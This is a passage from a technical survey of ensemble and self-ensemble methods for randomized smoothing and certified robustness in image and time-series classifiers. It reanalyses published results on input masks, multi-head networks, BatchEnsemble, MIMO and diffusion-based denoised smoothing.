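| ChlorineConcentration, InceptionTime, σ = 0.4 | 0.243 → 0.145 | 0.361 → 0.223 | 0.532 → 0.311 | 0.540 → 0.326 |
| SyntheticControl, InceptionTime, σ = 1.6 | 1.182 → 1.167 | 1.196 → 1.176 | 1.469 → 0.661 | 1.315 → 0.864 |
| CricketX, InceptionTime, σ = 0.8 | 1.463 → 1.204 | 1.520 → 1.266 | 1.537 → 1.237 | 1.575 → 1.260 |
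| CricketY, MACNN, σ = 1.6 | 1.619 → 1.221 | 1.777 → 1.322 | 1.699 → 1.103 | 1.965 → 1.220 |

On SyntheticControl, scattered masks go from 24% better than one network to 43% worse. On CricketY, the 21% advantage of contiguous masks disappears. The large gains on ChlorineConcentration remain.

Applying the correction to all 90 settings changes the overall comparison.

| Higher corrected ACR | InceptionTime | LSTM-FCN | MACNN | Total |
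|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five networks above one | 25 of 30 | 28 | 27 | 80 of 90 |
| Scattered masks above one network | 19 | 10 | 8 | 37 |
| Contiguous masks above one network | 19 | 10 | 15 | 44 |
| Scattered masks above five networks | 7 | 4 | 6 | 17 |
| Contiguous masks above five networks | 10 | 3 | 15 | 28 |

Five separate networks now have a higher ACR than one network in almost every setting, while masking one network raises its ACR in fewer than half. A few of these comparisons depend on the last printed digit, but too few to change the overall pattern. With MACNN, contiguous masks still match the deep ensemble, and each has the higher ACR in about half the settings.

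If the published average instead covers the radii of all inputs, including wrongly classified ones, the standard ACR cannot be calculated from the published figures. The paper links to code on GitHub that should show how the average was calculated.

The radii also do not match the described procedure. On CBF at σ = 0.1, several ACRs are 0.248. With 1,000 draws and 99.9% confidence, the Rényi formula gives at most 0.203, and the formula of Cohen and colleagues gives at most 0.246. Dong and colleagues may have used a different formula, a looser confidence bound or more draws than they state. If they treated all four methods alike, the discrepancy affects the radii more than the ranking of the methods.

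### The chlorine dataset

Masking helps most on ChlorineConcentration, where the corrected ACR is higher than one network's in 22 of 30 comparisons across both kinds of mask. On the other five datasets, scattered masks outperform one network in 26 of 75 settings and contiguous masks in 33, compared with 68 for five separate networks.

The gains on this dataset are hard to interpret because a classifier that ignores its input would also score well. The largest of the three classes contains 2,307 of the 4,307 series, so always choosing it gives an accuracy of about 53.6%. At σ = 1.6, every method has an accuracy between 53.7% and 55.1%. The noise is then 1.6 times as strong as the variation in the series itself, which leaves little signal for the networks to use.

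A classifier that always gives the same answer has unanimous votes, so every radius reaches the ceiling. Using the ceiling from the formula of Cohen and colleagues, its standard ACR would be about 0.53 at σ = 0.4 and 2.11 at σ = 1.6, compared with the highest corrected ACRs of 0.40 and 2.04 at those noise levels. It also beats every method at σ = 0.2 and σ = 0.8.

Masks could therefore raise the ACR here by making the network choose the largest class more often. With InceptionTime at σ = 0.2, scattered masks raised the reported ACR from 0.188 to 0.246 while accuracy fell from 74.6% to 66.8%, which is consistent with this explanation. The same figures could also result if the network recognized some inputs more consistently and others less accurately. The paper reports only totals, not the per-class results that would distinguish the two explanations.

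Without noise, simple classifiers are much more accurate than always giving the same answer. Dau and colleagues report an accuracy of 65.0% for copying the label of the most similar training series. A support vector machine, an older method that separates classes with a wide-margin boundary, reached 77.6% in *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Time-Series Classification* (2025). The InceptionTime networks reached 82.1% at σ = 0.1, so they had learned to recognize the classes at low noise. At σ = 0.4, where the paper shows its largest relative gains, the four methods were between 58.5% and 61.7% accurate.

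Dau and colleagues also warn about small selections of datasets, using an example that involves masking. They deleted the first quarter of every series before comparing series point by point. For this classifier, deleting the same points from every series is equivalent to setting them to zero, so the change amounts to one fixed contiguous mask with a keep ratio of 0.75.

This arbitrary deletion reduced the error from 35.0% to 31.1% on ChlorineConcentration and from 14.8% to 8.0% on CBF, two of the six datasets in the mask experiments. Reporting only 20 favourable datasets could make it look like a good method, but it reduced the error by at least one percentage point on only 19 of the 85 datasets then in the archive. The six datasets also provide fewer than six independent tests, because the three cricket datasets record the same kinds of signal along different axes.

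### Resistance to attacks

Dong and colleagues also attacked the networks directly at σ = 0.4 using projected gradient descent, which changes the input in small steps to increase the classifier's error while keeping the total change within a set ℓ₂ distance. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Dataset and attack size | No smoothing | One network | Five networks | Scattered masks | Contiguous masks |
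|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChlorineConcentration, 0.25 | 98% | 55% | 35% | 24% | 26% |
| ChlorineConcentration, 0.50 | 99% | 79% | 54% | 47% | 50% |
| ChlorineConcentration, 1.00 | 100% | 96% | 93% | 84% | 87% |
| CricketX, 0.25 | 22% | 12% | 8% | 10% | 9% |
| CricketX, 0.50 | 43% | 18% | 14% | 18% | 20% |
| CricketX, 1.00 | 67% | 32% | 25% | 33% | 39% |

These results do not depend on how the ACR was averaged, and they show the same difference between datasets. On ChlorineConcentration, masks resisted the attacks better than five separate networks, though a tendency to choose the largest class would help here too. On CricketX, masks were slightly better than one network against the smallest attack and no better against larger ones, while five separate networks were best against all of them.

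Because the smoothed classifier adds random noise to its input, an attacker who averages the gradient over many noisy copies gets a more reliable direction than one who uses a single copy. The paper does not specify which method its attack uses, so a stronger attack might succeed more often.

### Later work on masked time series

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the mask experiments. The closest later test, in *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (Han, 2025), used similar masks without certificates. Scattered masks hid half the points, and contiguous ones hid a quarter of the series in short stretches. Each prediction used one new random mask, with no averaging over masks.

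Across the archive, InceptionTime's accuracy was 82.3% without masks, 77.9% with scattered masks and 75.2% with contiguous ones. These masks hid much more of the input than those of Dong and colleagues, so larger drops in accuracy are unsurprising.

Han then averaged six separately trained networks. Two used the two kinds of mask, three used added noise or smoothing, and one used unchanged inputs. This ensemble reached 83.9% accuracy and resisted attacks better than a single ordinary network. Under projected gradient descent, for example, its accuracy was 55.9%, compared with 43.7% for the single network. Training the ensemble took 6.5 times as long as training one network, so the masks saved no training time here. The experiment shows that networks trained with masks can be useful members of a deep ensemble, but it doesn't test whether several masks on one network can replace that ensemble.

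ℓ₂ certificates may not suit time series, because moving a sharp peak by one time step can change the series by a large ℓ₂ distance without changing its meaning. *Fortifying Time Series* therefore adapts randomized smoothing to dynamic time warping, a measure that allows for small shifts in timing. Its certificates apply to anomaly detection rather than classification, so its results cannot be compared directly with those for masks.

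## Several heads or sub-networks inside one network

Input masks create ensemble members without changing the network. Other self-ensembles vary the network's hidden values or weights, so one training run gives several related predictors. Random Self-Ensemble, an early example by Liu and colleagues (2017), creates its members with noise layers. These layers add noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the image (for pixel values between 0 and 1) and 0.1 to the hidden values before each later convolution.

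The network has to train with this noise. When Liu and colleagues added noise only at prediction time, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 20% even without an attack. When they also added noise during training, averaging 50 runs raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points over a single run under weak attacks, but lowered it under the strongest attacks. They suggest that most runs are wrong under the strongest attacks, so a single run is more likely than the average to be right by chance, as happens when the mean margin is negative.

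Random Self-Ensemble has no certificates, but they would be easy to add. Its first noise layer already adds Gaussian noise to the input, and the theorem of Cohen and colleagues still applies with the inner noise layers because it allows a random base classifier. Each run's top class would count as one vote at σ = 0.2. With 50 runs, the certified radius could not exceed 0.23. More runs would raise that limit but not p_A, the probability that a run votes for the top class, because each run would be a separate vote.

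### Four ways to share weights

Monte Carlo dropout switches off random hidden units during both training and prediction, and averages the predictions from several runs, each with a new random selection of units switched off. Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues (2020) argue in *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation* that this makes the runs too similar. Any unit may have to work with any other, so training pushes all the combinations towards the same answers.

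Masksembles uses a few fixed masks, four in the main experiments. The masks zero out hidden units or whole channels, not parts of the input. Each training example passes through the network under one randomly chosen mask, and at prediction time the network runs once per mask.

A scale S controls how much the masks overlap. Each mask keeps a share 1/S of the units, so two random masks have about 1/S² of the units in common and together cover about 2/S − 1/S². Their overlap, measured as intersection over union, is therefore about 1/(2S − 1). At S = 1 all masks are identical, and at S = 2 the overlap is about one third. At very large S the masks select almost separate sub-networks, as in a deep ensemble. With an unlimited number of masks, the method becomes Monte Carlo dropout.

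Reducing the overlap between members leaves each one with fewer units unless the network grows. On CIFAR-10, Masksembles needed a network 2.3 times the usual size to match the 92% accuracy of four separate networks. A single network reached 89%. On ImageNet, with a network of the usual size, the accuracy of Masksembles fell from 72% to 70% as the overlap decreased, compared with 71% for a single ordinary network and 74% for four separate ones.

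BatchEnsemble, which Wen, Tran and Ba introduced in 2020, gives each member its own rescaling of the same weights. In a layer with weight matrix W, member i multiplies the inputs by a vector s_i and the outputs by a vector r_i, entry by entry. This is equivalent to using the weight matrix W ∘ (r_i s_iᵀ), where ∘ is entry-by-entry multiplication. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, and each member adds 1,024 numbers.

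MIMO (multi-input multi-output) fits several sub-networks into one network. In *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction* (2020), Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues widened the input layer to take three images at once and gave the network three output layers. During training, the three images are different, and each output layer classifies its own image. Features of the other two images don't help with this, so the network develops a separate pathway for each image. At prediction time, all three inputs receive the same image, and the network averages the three outputs.

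| Method | What the members share | What each member has to itself | Computation for k members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | All weights | A random selection of hidden units | k runs |
| Masksembles | Weights of units that several masks keep | A fixed selection of hidden units | k runs |
| BatchEnsemble | The weight matrices | Two scaling vectors per layer | k runs |
| MIMO | All layers except the first and last | Its input weights and output layer | 1 run |
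| Multi-head network | The early layers | The late layers | 1 run of the early layers, k of the late ones |

The time per image, in the last column, matters most for certification, which repeats the computation for every noise draw. Havasi and colleagues measured 0.63 milliseconds for one network, 0.64 for MIMO with three members, and about 2.5 for four members using either BatchEnsemble or separate networks. BatchEnsemble therefore uses less memory than separate networks but takes about as long to run.

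### How far the members disagree

*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compared networks trained from different random starts with variants drawn from around each trained network by dropout and three other methods. The variants' predictions were close to those of the network they came from, even when their weights were far from the original ones. Networks from different random starts disagreed much more at the same accuracy, and this gap widened with harder datasets and more powerful networks.

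*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) repeats the usual explanation that training from different random starts leads to different solutions in separate regions of low loss. Variants of one network all stay in the same region.

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these methods on CIFAR-10 using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the members' output probabilities are from their average. It is zero if all members output the same probabilities.

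| Members | Ordinary test images | Heavily corrupted images | House numbers (not in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.022 | 0.088 | 0.122 |
| Separately trained networks | 0.037 | 0.176 | 0.277 |

Dropout gave about half the disagreement of separate networks, and BatchEnsemble gave about a twentieth. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, the BatchEnsemble members had almost the same weights and almost never disagreed. Zamyatin and colleagues trained for only 75 passes through the data, and they note that the original BatchEnsemble experiments used larger networks and at least 250 passes.

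Havasi and colleagues trained a large network for 250 passes and found noticeable diversity in BatchEnsemble, although its members were still strongly correlated. The longer training may explain this diversity. A network that branches into separate heads after two of its three groups of layers showed the same pattern. Heads that shared everything except the output layer gave almost identical predictions on all test images. Only the MIMO sub-networks disagreed as much as separately trained networks.

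These measurements compare the members' predictions, but the steadiness of the votes depends on how similarly the members respond to the same noise (ζ_p). Members that compute nearly the same function must respond similarly, so averaging the BatchEnsemble members of Zamyatin and colleagues would hardly reduce the noise variance. Networks that disagree can also respond similarly to noise. Separately trained networks often disagree, yet Horváth and colleagues measured a ζ_p of about 0.82 between them on one image.

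Fixed input masks and multi-head networks seem to be the only self-ensembles described so far that have published certified radii. The studies of Monte Carlo dropout, Masksembles, BatchEnsemble and MIMO measure accuracy and calibration (how well the output probabilities match the frequency of correct answers).

MIMO looks like the most promising of the untested methods, since certifying it would take about as long as certifying one ordinary network. The main doubt is whether one network has enough capacity for several sub-networks. On CIFAR, performance peaked at two to four sub-networks, and on ImageNet an ordinary ResNet50 could not fit even two independent ones. Classifying noisy images is harder, so it may leave even less capacity for additional sub-networks.

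### SPACTE: five heads on a shared backbone

In *On Multi-head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022), Fang, Tao and colleagues designed a multi-head network for randomized smoothing and called the method SPACTE, for self-paced circular teaching. The journal version, *Multi-head ensemble of smoothed classifiers for certified robustness* (2025), renames it SOME but keeps the same components. The results below come from the preprint.

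The network is a CIFAR-10 ResNet110, which has three groups of layers. The five heads share the first two groups as a backbone, and each head has its own copy of the third group and the output layer. The average of the five heads' logits decides each vote, so the standard certificate applies.

Fang and colleagues count this as one network, but its backbone and five heads have about four times the parameters of an ordinary ResNet110, compared with five times for a deep ensemble of five. Each head contains only 34% of the ResNet110's layers but about 75% of its parameters, because the later layers are wider.

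#### The orthogonality penalty

The training loss includes a penalty for each pair of heads to keep them from becoming identical. The penalty grows with the square of the inner product of the two heads' weight vectors, so it is smallest when the vectors are at right angles.

Two heads can react similarly to noise even if their weight vectors are at right angles. Suppose the backbone produces two features that react independently to noise, with variances of 9 and 1. If one head's margin is the sum of the features and the other's is their difference, the weight vectors are at right angles. Each margin has a variance of 10, but their covariance is 9 − 1 = 8, so their correlation is 0.8, because most of the noise in both margins comes from the first feature. Diversity Regularized Training avoids this by penalizing the gradients with respect to the input.

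The penalty may also have little effect. Fort and colleagues found that separately trained networks already have weight vectors almost at right angles to each other without any penalty. Fang and colleagues did not test the penalty on its own.

#### Circular teaching

Circular teaching makes each head decide how much its neighbour learns from each training image.

1. Each head classifies two noisy copies of every image in the batch. The average of its two losses is the smoothed loss L, which is low if the head gives the correct class a high probability on both copies.
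2. If L is at most a threshold λ, the image counts as easy for that head and gets a weight of 1. Otherwise it gets the smaller weight (1 + e^(−λ)) / (1 + e^(L−λ)).
3. Head 1 passes its weights to head 2, head 2 to head 3, and so on, with head 5 passing its weights to head 1. Each head trains on the batch with the weights it received.

The threshold starts at about 2.3, which is the loss from assigning equal probability to all ten classes. If head 1 has a smoothed loss of 3 on an image while the threshold is at this value, head 2 trains on that image with a weight of 0.37.

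The method also has a rule that weights the head with the lowest loss differently from the others. At the default setting with five heads, this rule gives every head a weight of 0.2, so it has no effect.

### Separating the structure from the training

Fang and colleagues emphasize the comparison between five heads with circular teaching and five separately trained networks. At σ = 1.00 with Gaussian augmentation, the ACR is 0.532 for one network, 0.601 for the five separate networks, and 0.656 for the five heads. This comparison changes both the structure and the training, which they vary separately in further experiments.

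| Base classifier, Gaussian augmentation | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.450 | 0.535 | 0.532 |
| Five heads, ordinary training | 0.508 | 0.629 | 0.590 |
| Five networks, trained separately | 0.530 | 0.634 | 0.601 |
| Five heads, SPACTE training | 0.537 | 0.668 | 0.656 |
| Five networks, SPACTE training | 0.535 | 0.673 | 0.675 |

When five full networks also train with SPACTE, they reach an ACR of 0.675 at σ = 1.00, higher than that of the five heads. At the two lower noise levels, the ACRs of the heads and the full networks differ by no more than 0.005, which is about the variation between random seeds that Horváth and colleagues measured for small networks. With ordinary training, the separate networks have a higher ACR than the heads at all three noise levels. The advantage of the five heads over separately trained networks therefore comes from the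 training scheme.

The heads share two thirds of their layers but still achieve most of the gain from averaging. With ordinary training, they provide 73%, 95% and 84% of the ACR increase from five separate networks at the three noise levels. Fang and colleagues also tried heads that branch off later and contain only 17% of the layers. These gained less, as one would expect if sharing more layers makes the members more alike.

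The results are less clear with stronger training methods. SmoothMix, one of the two stronger methods in the next table, trains on mixtures of clean images and adversarial examples.

| Training method | σ | One network | Five networks, trained separately | Five heads, ordinary training | Five heads, SPACTE training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.25 | 0.546 | 0.577 | 0.573 | 0.580 |
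| Consistency | 0.50 | 0.708 | 0.741 | 0.744 | 0.745 |
| Consistency | 1.00 | 0.778 | 0.809 | 0.774 | 0.830 |
| SmoothMix | 0.25 | 0.545 | 0.585 | 0.588 | 0.589 |
| SmoothMix | 0.50 | 0.728 | 0.755 | 0.750 | 0.759 |
| SmoothMix | 1.00 | 0.826 | 0.831 | 0.859 | 0.870 |

At σ = 0.25 and 0.50, heads with ordinary training are within 0.005 of separate networks, and circular teaching adds at most 0.009. At σ = 1.00, the heads are clearly worse than separate networks when both use consistency regularization, but clearly better when both use SmoothMix. Each figure comes from a single comparison on 500 images, so these reversals may be partly chance. Fang and colleagues did not train five full networks with SPACTE for these two methods.

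### Why circular teaching raises the radius

Fang and colleagues attribute the gain from circular teaching to greater diversity among the heads, but they do not report correlations between heads. Their direct evidence is that, over 10,000 noise draws on one randomly chosen test image, fewer draws gave a negative margin with circular teaching. A higher mean margin would also reduce the number of negative margins, even if diversity did not change.

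Another possible explanation is that circular teaching reduces the weight of hard images. Sun and colleagues showed that concentrating training on easy images raises ACR even for a single network. The certified accuracies with SmoothMix fit this explanation.

| Base classifier, SmoothMix | σ = 0.50, r = 0 | σ = 0.50, r = 1.75 | σ = 1.00, r = 0 | σ = 1.00, r = 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 61.4% | 20.6% | 43.4% | 16.2% |
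| Five networks, trained separately | 59.8% | 22.6% | 43.8% | 15.8% |
| Five heads, ordinary training | 59.0% | 23.0% | 44.0% | 17.4% |
| Five heads, SPACTE training | 53.4% | 25.6% | 38.4% | 19.0% |

Circular teaching lowers the heads' accuracy at r = 0 by 5.6 points for both noise levels and raises it by 1.6 to 2.6 points at the largest radii. The classifier with the highest ACR that Fang and colleagues report, 0.870, classifies fewer images correctly than a single network does.

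With Gaussian augmentation, however, circular teaching improves accuracy at both small and large radii. At σ = 1.00, it raises accuracy from 49.4% to 50.6% at r = 0 and from 8.0% to 10.6% at r = 2.25. Some of this gain may come from using two noisy copies of each image, since the standard Gaussian method uses one. Training a single network on two copies, weighted by its own smoothed loss, would show how much of the gain depends on having several heads.

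### Computing costs

Fang and colleagues timed the methods on one graphics card at σ = 1.00, using 100,000 noise draws per image.

| | One network | Five networks | Five heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per noisy copy | 0.26 billion | 1.28 billion | 0.59 billion |
| Certifying one image | 17.3 s | 91.3 s | 30.3 s |
| Training, Gaussian augmentation | 1.7 h | 8.3 h | 6.5 h |
| Training, consistency regularization | 3.3 h | 16.3 h | 6.4 h |

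The heads certify an image in a third of the time that five networks need, because the backbone processes each noisy copy only once. The saving in training time is 60% with consistency regularization, which also uses two noisy copies per image, but only about 20% with Gaussian augmentation, where SPACTE doubles the number of copies.

Fang and colleagues also used a faster card to compare five SmoothMix heads with the published results of Diversity Regularized Training on 1,000 test images. The heads had an ACR of 0.577, 0.753 and 0.818 at the three noise levels, compared with 0.551, 0.760 and 0.868 for the best sets of three networks with Diversity Regularized Training. The heads took about 12 seconds to certify an image, compared with 24 for the three networks, but their ACR was 6% lower at σ = 1.00.

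The heads' 0.818 is also well below the 0.870 the same method reached on 500 images. Ten separate SmoothAdv networks dropped similarly, from 0.855 to 0.815, so the smaller test set was probably easier at this noise level. Changing the test set can therefore change the ACR by more than most of the gains from averaging at σ = 1.00.

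## Several denoised copies of one input

The base classifiers described so far learned to cope with noise during training. Denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead removes most of the noise before classification. A separate network, the denoiser, estimates the clean image from each noisy copy, and an ordinary classifier labels that estimate. The denoiser and classifier together form one base classifier, so the certificate of Cohen and colleagues applies unchanged.

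An ensemble can average the results of using several denoisers, running one random denoiser several times on the same noisy copy, or classifying several variants of one denoised image.

### Four denoisers with one classifier

Horváth and colleagues combined four denoisers from Salman and colleagues, each trained on a different schedule, with a single ResNet110 trained on clean images. The table compares this ensemble with the strongest single denoiser on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25.

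| | ACR | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.50 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One denoiser | 0.378 | 76.4% | 56.6% | 36.8% | 19.2% |
| Four denoisers | 0.445 | 75.2% | 62.2% | 45.8% | 29.0% |

The ACR rises by about 18%, but from a low starting point. A single ResNet110 trained on noisy images already had an ACR of 0.450 in the same study.

The four denoisers make partly different errors on the same noisy copy, so averaging reduces both the noise variance and the training variance that comes from the denoisers. It cannot reduce the classifier's training variance, because all four members share the classifier. If that classifier mislabels an image even without noise, better denoising will rarely help.

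### Diffusion models as denoisers

In 2022 Carlini and colleagues replaced the specially trained denoiser with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into images by removing the noise in small steps. Such a model trains on mixtures of the form

x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε,

where x is a clean image, ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and a falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise gets stronger. Multiplying a noisy copy x + δ by √a gives it exactly this form if a = 1/(1 + σ²), with σ measured on the model's own pixel scale. At σ = 0.5, for example, a is 0.8. The model then estimates the noise, and subtracting the estimate gives a clean image in a single pass.

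The denoised copy is close to an average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy copy, weighted by their probability. Strong noise leaves many candidates, so their average is blurred.

One diffusion denoiser did about as well as the four older denoisers together. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the diffusion denoiser with an ordinary ResNet110 reached certified accuracies of 79.0%, 62.0%, 45.8% and 32.6% at the radii in the table above. These are the best results over three noise levels, which slightly favours the diffusion model at the larger radii.

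### Repeated runs of a random denoiser

Repeating a single-pass denoising of the same noisy copy is pointless because it gives the same image every time. A diffusion model can also remove the noise over several steps, adding a little fresh noise after each one, so that separate runs on the same noisy copy produce different clean images. In the ideal case, the chance that a run produces a given image depends on how common that image is in the data and how likely the original noise was to turn it into the noisy copy.

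Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, used these differences to build a self-ensemble.

1. Add one draw of Gaussian noise to the input.
2. Run the diffusion model 40 times on this noisy copy, with ten denoising steps per run.
3. Classify the 40 resulting images. The most frequent label is one vote.
4. Repeat this for every noise draw (100,000 on CIFAR-10 and 10,000 on ImageNet) and certify from the votes as usual.

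The variance of the margin has one part v_in from the noise added to the input and another part v_den from the random denoising steps. All K runs on a noisy copy share the first part but not the second, so their average has variance

v_in + v_den / K.

This is the variance formula for ensembles with a member correlation of v_in/(v_in + v_den). Averaging ten runs removes 90% of v_den, and averaging 40 removes 97.5%, which fits Xiao and colleagues' finding that certified accuracy almost stops improving at 40 runs. More runs do not reduce v_in or the training variance of the denoiser and the classifier.

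Suppose 70% of the clean images that a run might produce are cats and 30% are dogs. A single run gives "dog" 30% of the time, while a vote over 40 runs gives "cat" more than 99% of the time. If the noise hides so much of the original cat that only 40% of the possible images are cats, the vote will usually be "dog", and more runs make that more likely.

A single-pass denoiser has no v_den, so DensePure's vote over runs removes variation that its own random steps add, much as averaging over input masks removes variation that the masks add. The experiments support this, since using more denoising steps lowered certified accuracy without the vote but raised it with the vote.

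The advantage over a single pass must then come from classifying many sharp candidate images instead of one blurred average, which may look like neither a cat nor a dog when the input could be either. The table compares the two approaches with the same diffusion model and classifier. The single-pass results are from Xiao and colleagues.

| Data and noise level | r = 0 | r = 0.50 | r = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
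| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 88.0% → 87.6% | 56.2% → 64.6% | – |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.50 | 74.2% → 73.6% | 50.4% → 55.6% | 31.0% → 37.4% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.00 | 49.4% → 55.0% | 34.2% → 40.8% | 21.8% → 28.2% |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.25 | 82.0% → 84.0% | 74.0% → 77.8% | – |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.50 | 77.2% → 80.2% | 71.8% → 75.6% | 59.8% → 67.0% |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.00 | 64.6% → 67.8% | 57.8% → 61.4% | 49.2% → 55.6% |

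The gains are larger at r = 0.5 and above than at r = 0, and the largest is at r = 2.0 on ImageNet, where certified accuracy rises from 31.0% to 42.2%. On CIFAR-10, however, the deep ensembles of Horváth and colleagues certify slightly more images than DensePure at r = 1.0 (38.8% compared with 37.4%). Their small ResNets were trained only on CIFAR-10, while DensePure's classifier was also trained on a much larger image collection.

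DensePure needs 400 denoiser passes and 40 classifier passes for each noisy copy, while the single-pass method needs one of each. On one graphics card, Zhang and colleagues took 553 seconds to denoise 10,000 copies of an ImageNet image once. At that speed, DensePure would take about two and a half days per image. Xiao and colleagues also tried DensePure with ten runs of two steps each, or 20 denoiser passes. With two convolutional classifiers on ImageNet, this faster version still did better than a single pass at every noise level.

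### Adding a little noise back after denoising

DiffSmooth, the method of Zhang and colleagues, runs the computationally heavy denoising step only once for each noisy copy. It then makes 21 variants of the denoised image by adding weaker Gaussian noise, and averages the classifier's output probabilities over these variants. The class with the highest average gets one vote. The classifier is a network already trained on noisy images, usually at the weaker noise level.

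With many variants, the average approaches the classifier's mean output over a small region around the denoised image. Two noise draws usually produce slightly different denoised images, but the regions around them overlap, so the averaged outputs differ less than the outputs for the two images alone. Averaging over variants can therefore reduce v_in, which repeated runs of a random denoiser cannot do.

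The explanation requires denoised images to lie close together. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how far a denoised image can be from the original, but this limit is larger than the distance from the noisy copy to the original, so it doesn't guarantee that denoising brings the image closer. The evidence for the method is therefore experimental.

The table compares ACRs on CIFAR-10 with those of Horváth and colleagues. Every network is a ResNet110, and both studies used 500 test images and 100,000 draws.

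| Base classifier | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, one network | 0.450 | 0.535 | 0.532 |
| Gaussian, ten networks | 0.541 | 0.648 | 0.607 |
| Gaussian, one network with DiffSmooth | 0.556 | 0.760 | 0.784 |
| SmoothAdv, one network | 0.527 | 0.707 | 0.844 |
| SmoothAdv, ten networks | 0.560 | 0.730 | 0.855 |
| SmoothAdv, one network with DiffSmooth | 0.593 | 0.799 | 0.910 |

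DiffSmooth with one network has a higher ACR than an ensemble of ten networks in all six comparisons. Its noise strength was chosen from two to four options by their results on the test images, but the differences at σ = 0.50 and 1.00 are too large for this selection to explain. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, because DiffSmooth also uses a diffusion model. A CIFAR-10 diffusion model has about 50 million parameters, roughly three times as many as ten ResNet110s combined.

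Zhang and colleagues removed each part of the method in turn. Without the denoiser, the extra noise hardly helped on CIFAR-10, where the best ACR at σ = 0.50 was 0.538, compared with 0.534 for ordinary smoothing. On ImageNet, the extra noise cut the ACR from 0.640 to 0.333 or less.

Without the added noise, certified accuracy at r = 1.0 on ImageNet was 29.6%, compared with 48.2% for the full method. The network was trained on noisy images and does poorly on denoised ones, with an accuracy of only 48.0% at r = 0. Adding noise makes the images look more like its training data, which probably explains some of the difference. Averaging also contributes, since accuracy rose steadily as the number of variants increased from 1 to 21.

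The method also kept most of its advantage when all methods used the same number of classifier passes. With 20,000 draws and five variants of each, it certified 65.6% of CIFAR-10 images at r = 0.5, compared with 55.0% for 100,000 draws without added noise. Both results come from networks trained on extra unlabelled images. Denoising takes most of the time, so the version with fewer draws is also much faster.

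On ImageNet, the average certified radius (ACR) is a misleading way to compare DiffSmooth with deep ensembles. At σ = 0.25, DiffSmooth has higher certified accuracy than the ensemble of three networks from Horváth and colleagues, 66.2% against 65.6% at r = 0 and 59.2% against 57.0% at r = 0.5. But its ACR is lower, 0.478 against 0.545. DiffSmooth used 10,000 draws, which cap the radius at 0.80, while the ensemble used 100,000, which cap it at 0.95.

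DiffSmooth certifies nearly as many images as DensePure with one denoiser pass per noisy copy instead of 400. On ImageNet with BEiT, a large pretrained image classifier, DensePure certified 77.8%, 67.0% and 54.6% of the images at r = 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and DiffSmooth certified 77.2%, 63.2% and 53.0%. However, DiffSmooth needed 30 more epochs of training to adapt BEiT to noise, while DensePure uses the classifier unchanged.

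### Correcting the shift in the classifier's inputs

Denoised images differ systematically from the clean images on which an ordinary classifier trained. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trace this shift to errors in the estimated noise. If the true noise is ε and the diffusion model estimates ε̂, the single-pass result is

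x + σ(ε − ε̂).

On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the clean and denoised versions grew with σ, both in pixel values and on a measure of visual similarity.

Hedayatnia and colleagues adjust the classifier and leave the diffusion model unchanged. For each training image, their method draws random noise and adjusts it in small steps to maximize the classifier's error on the denoised image. It then trains the classifier on the resulting denoised image. They report higher certified accuracy than earlier methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. However, part of the original appeal of denoised smoothing was that it used an unmodified classifier, and this method gives that up.

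This training addresses an error that averaging over repeated runs would not fix, because blurred images lower the mean margin for every member.

### Choosing a noise level or an expert for each input

All these methods use one noise level for the whole test set, but some images have their largest certified radius at a low level and others at a high one. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2026) chooses the level separately for each input.

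Choosing σ from the input could invalidate the certificate, because an attacker's change to the input might also change σ. Their theorem therefore requires σ to be constant within some distance R_σ of the input. If ordinary smoothing with that σ certifies the class up to R_c, the prediction is safe up to the smaller of R_σ and R_c. For example, R_σ = 0.6 and R_c = 0.9 give a certified radius of 0.6.

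A second smoothed classifier chooses σ from a short list of levels, and the usual vote count certifies its choice. Each of the two certificates gets half of the allowed error probability α. In the main version, both classifiers receive images from a single-pass diffusion denoiser.

To train the classifier that chooses σ, they use 100 draws to estimate each training image's radius at every level. The targets reflect how much radius a wrong choice would lose. If the radii at three levels are 0, 1.6 and 0, the middle level gets a target probability of 71%. If they are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, it gets only 36%, because the other levels give nearly the same radius.

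On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy by 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at r = 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, relative to earlier methods that also adapt the noise to the input. The gains on ImageNet were 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at r = 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Certification takes about 60% more computation than standard smoothing.

The same design can route each input to one of several expert models instead of choosing a noise level for a single model. Only the chosen expert classifies the input, so a weak model doesn't worsen the result as it can in an average. The certified choice also avoids the flaw in cascades of certified networks. Routing doesn't make any expert's votes steadier, but each expert could itself be an ensemble.

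### What a deep ensemble might still add

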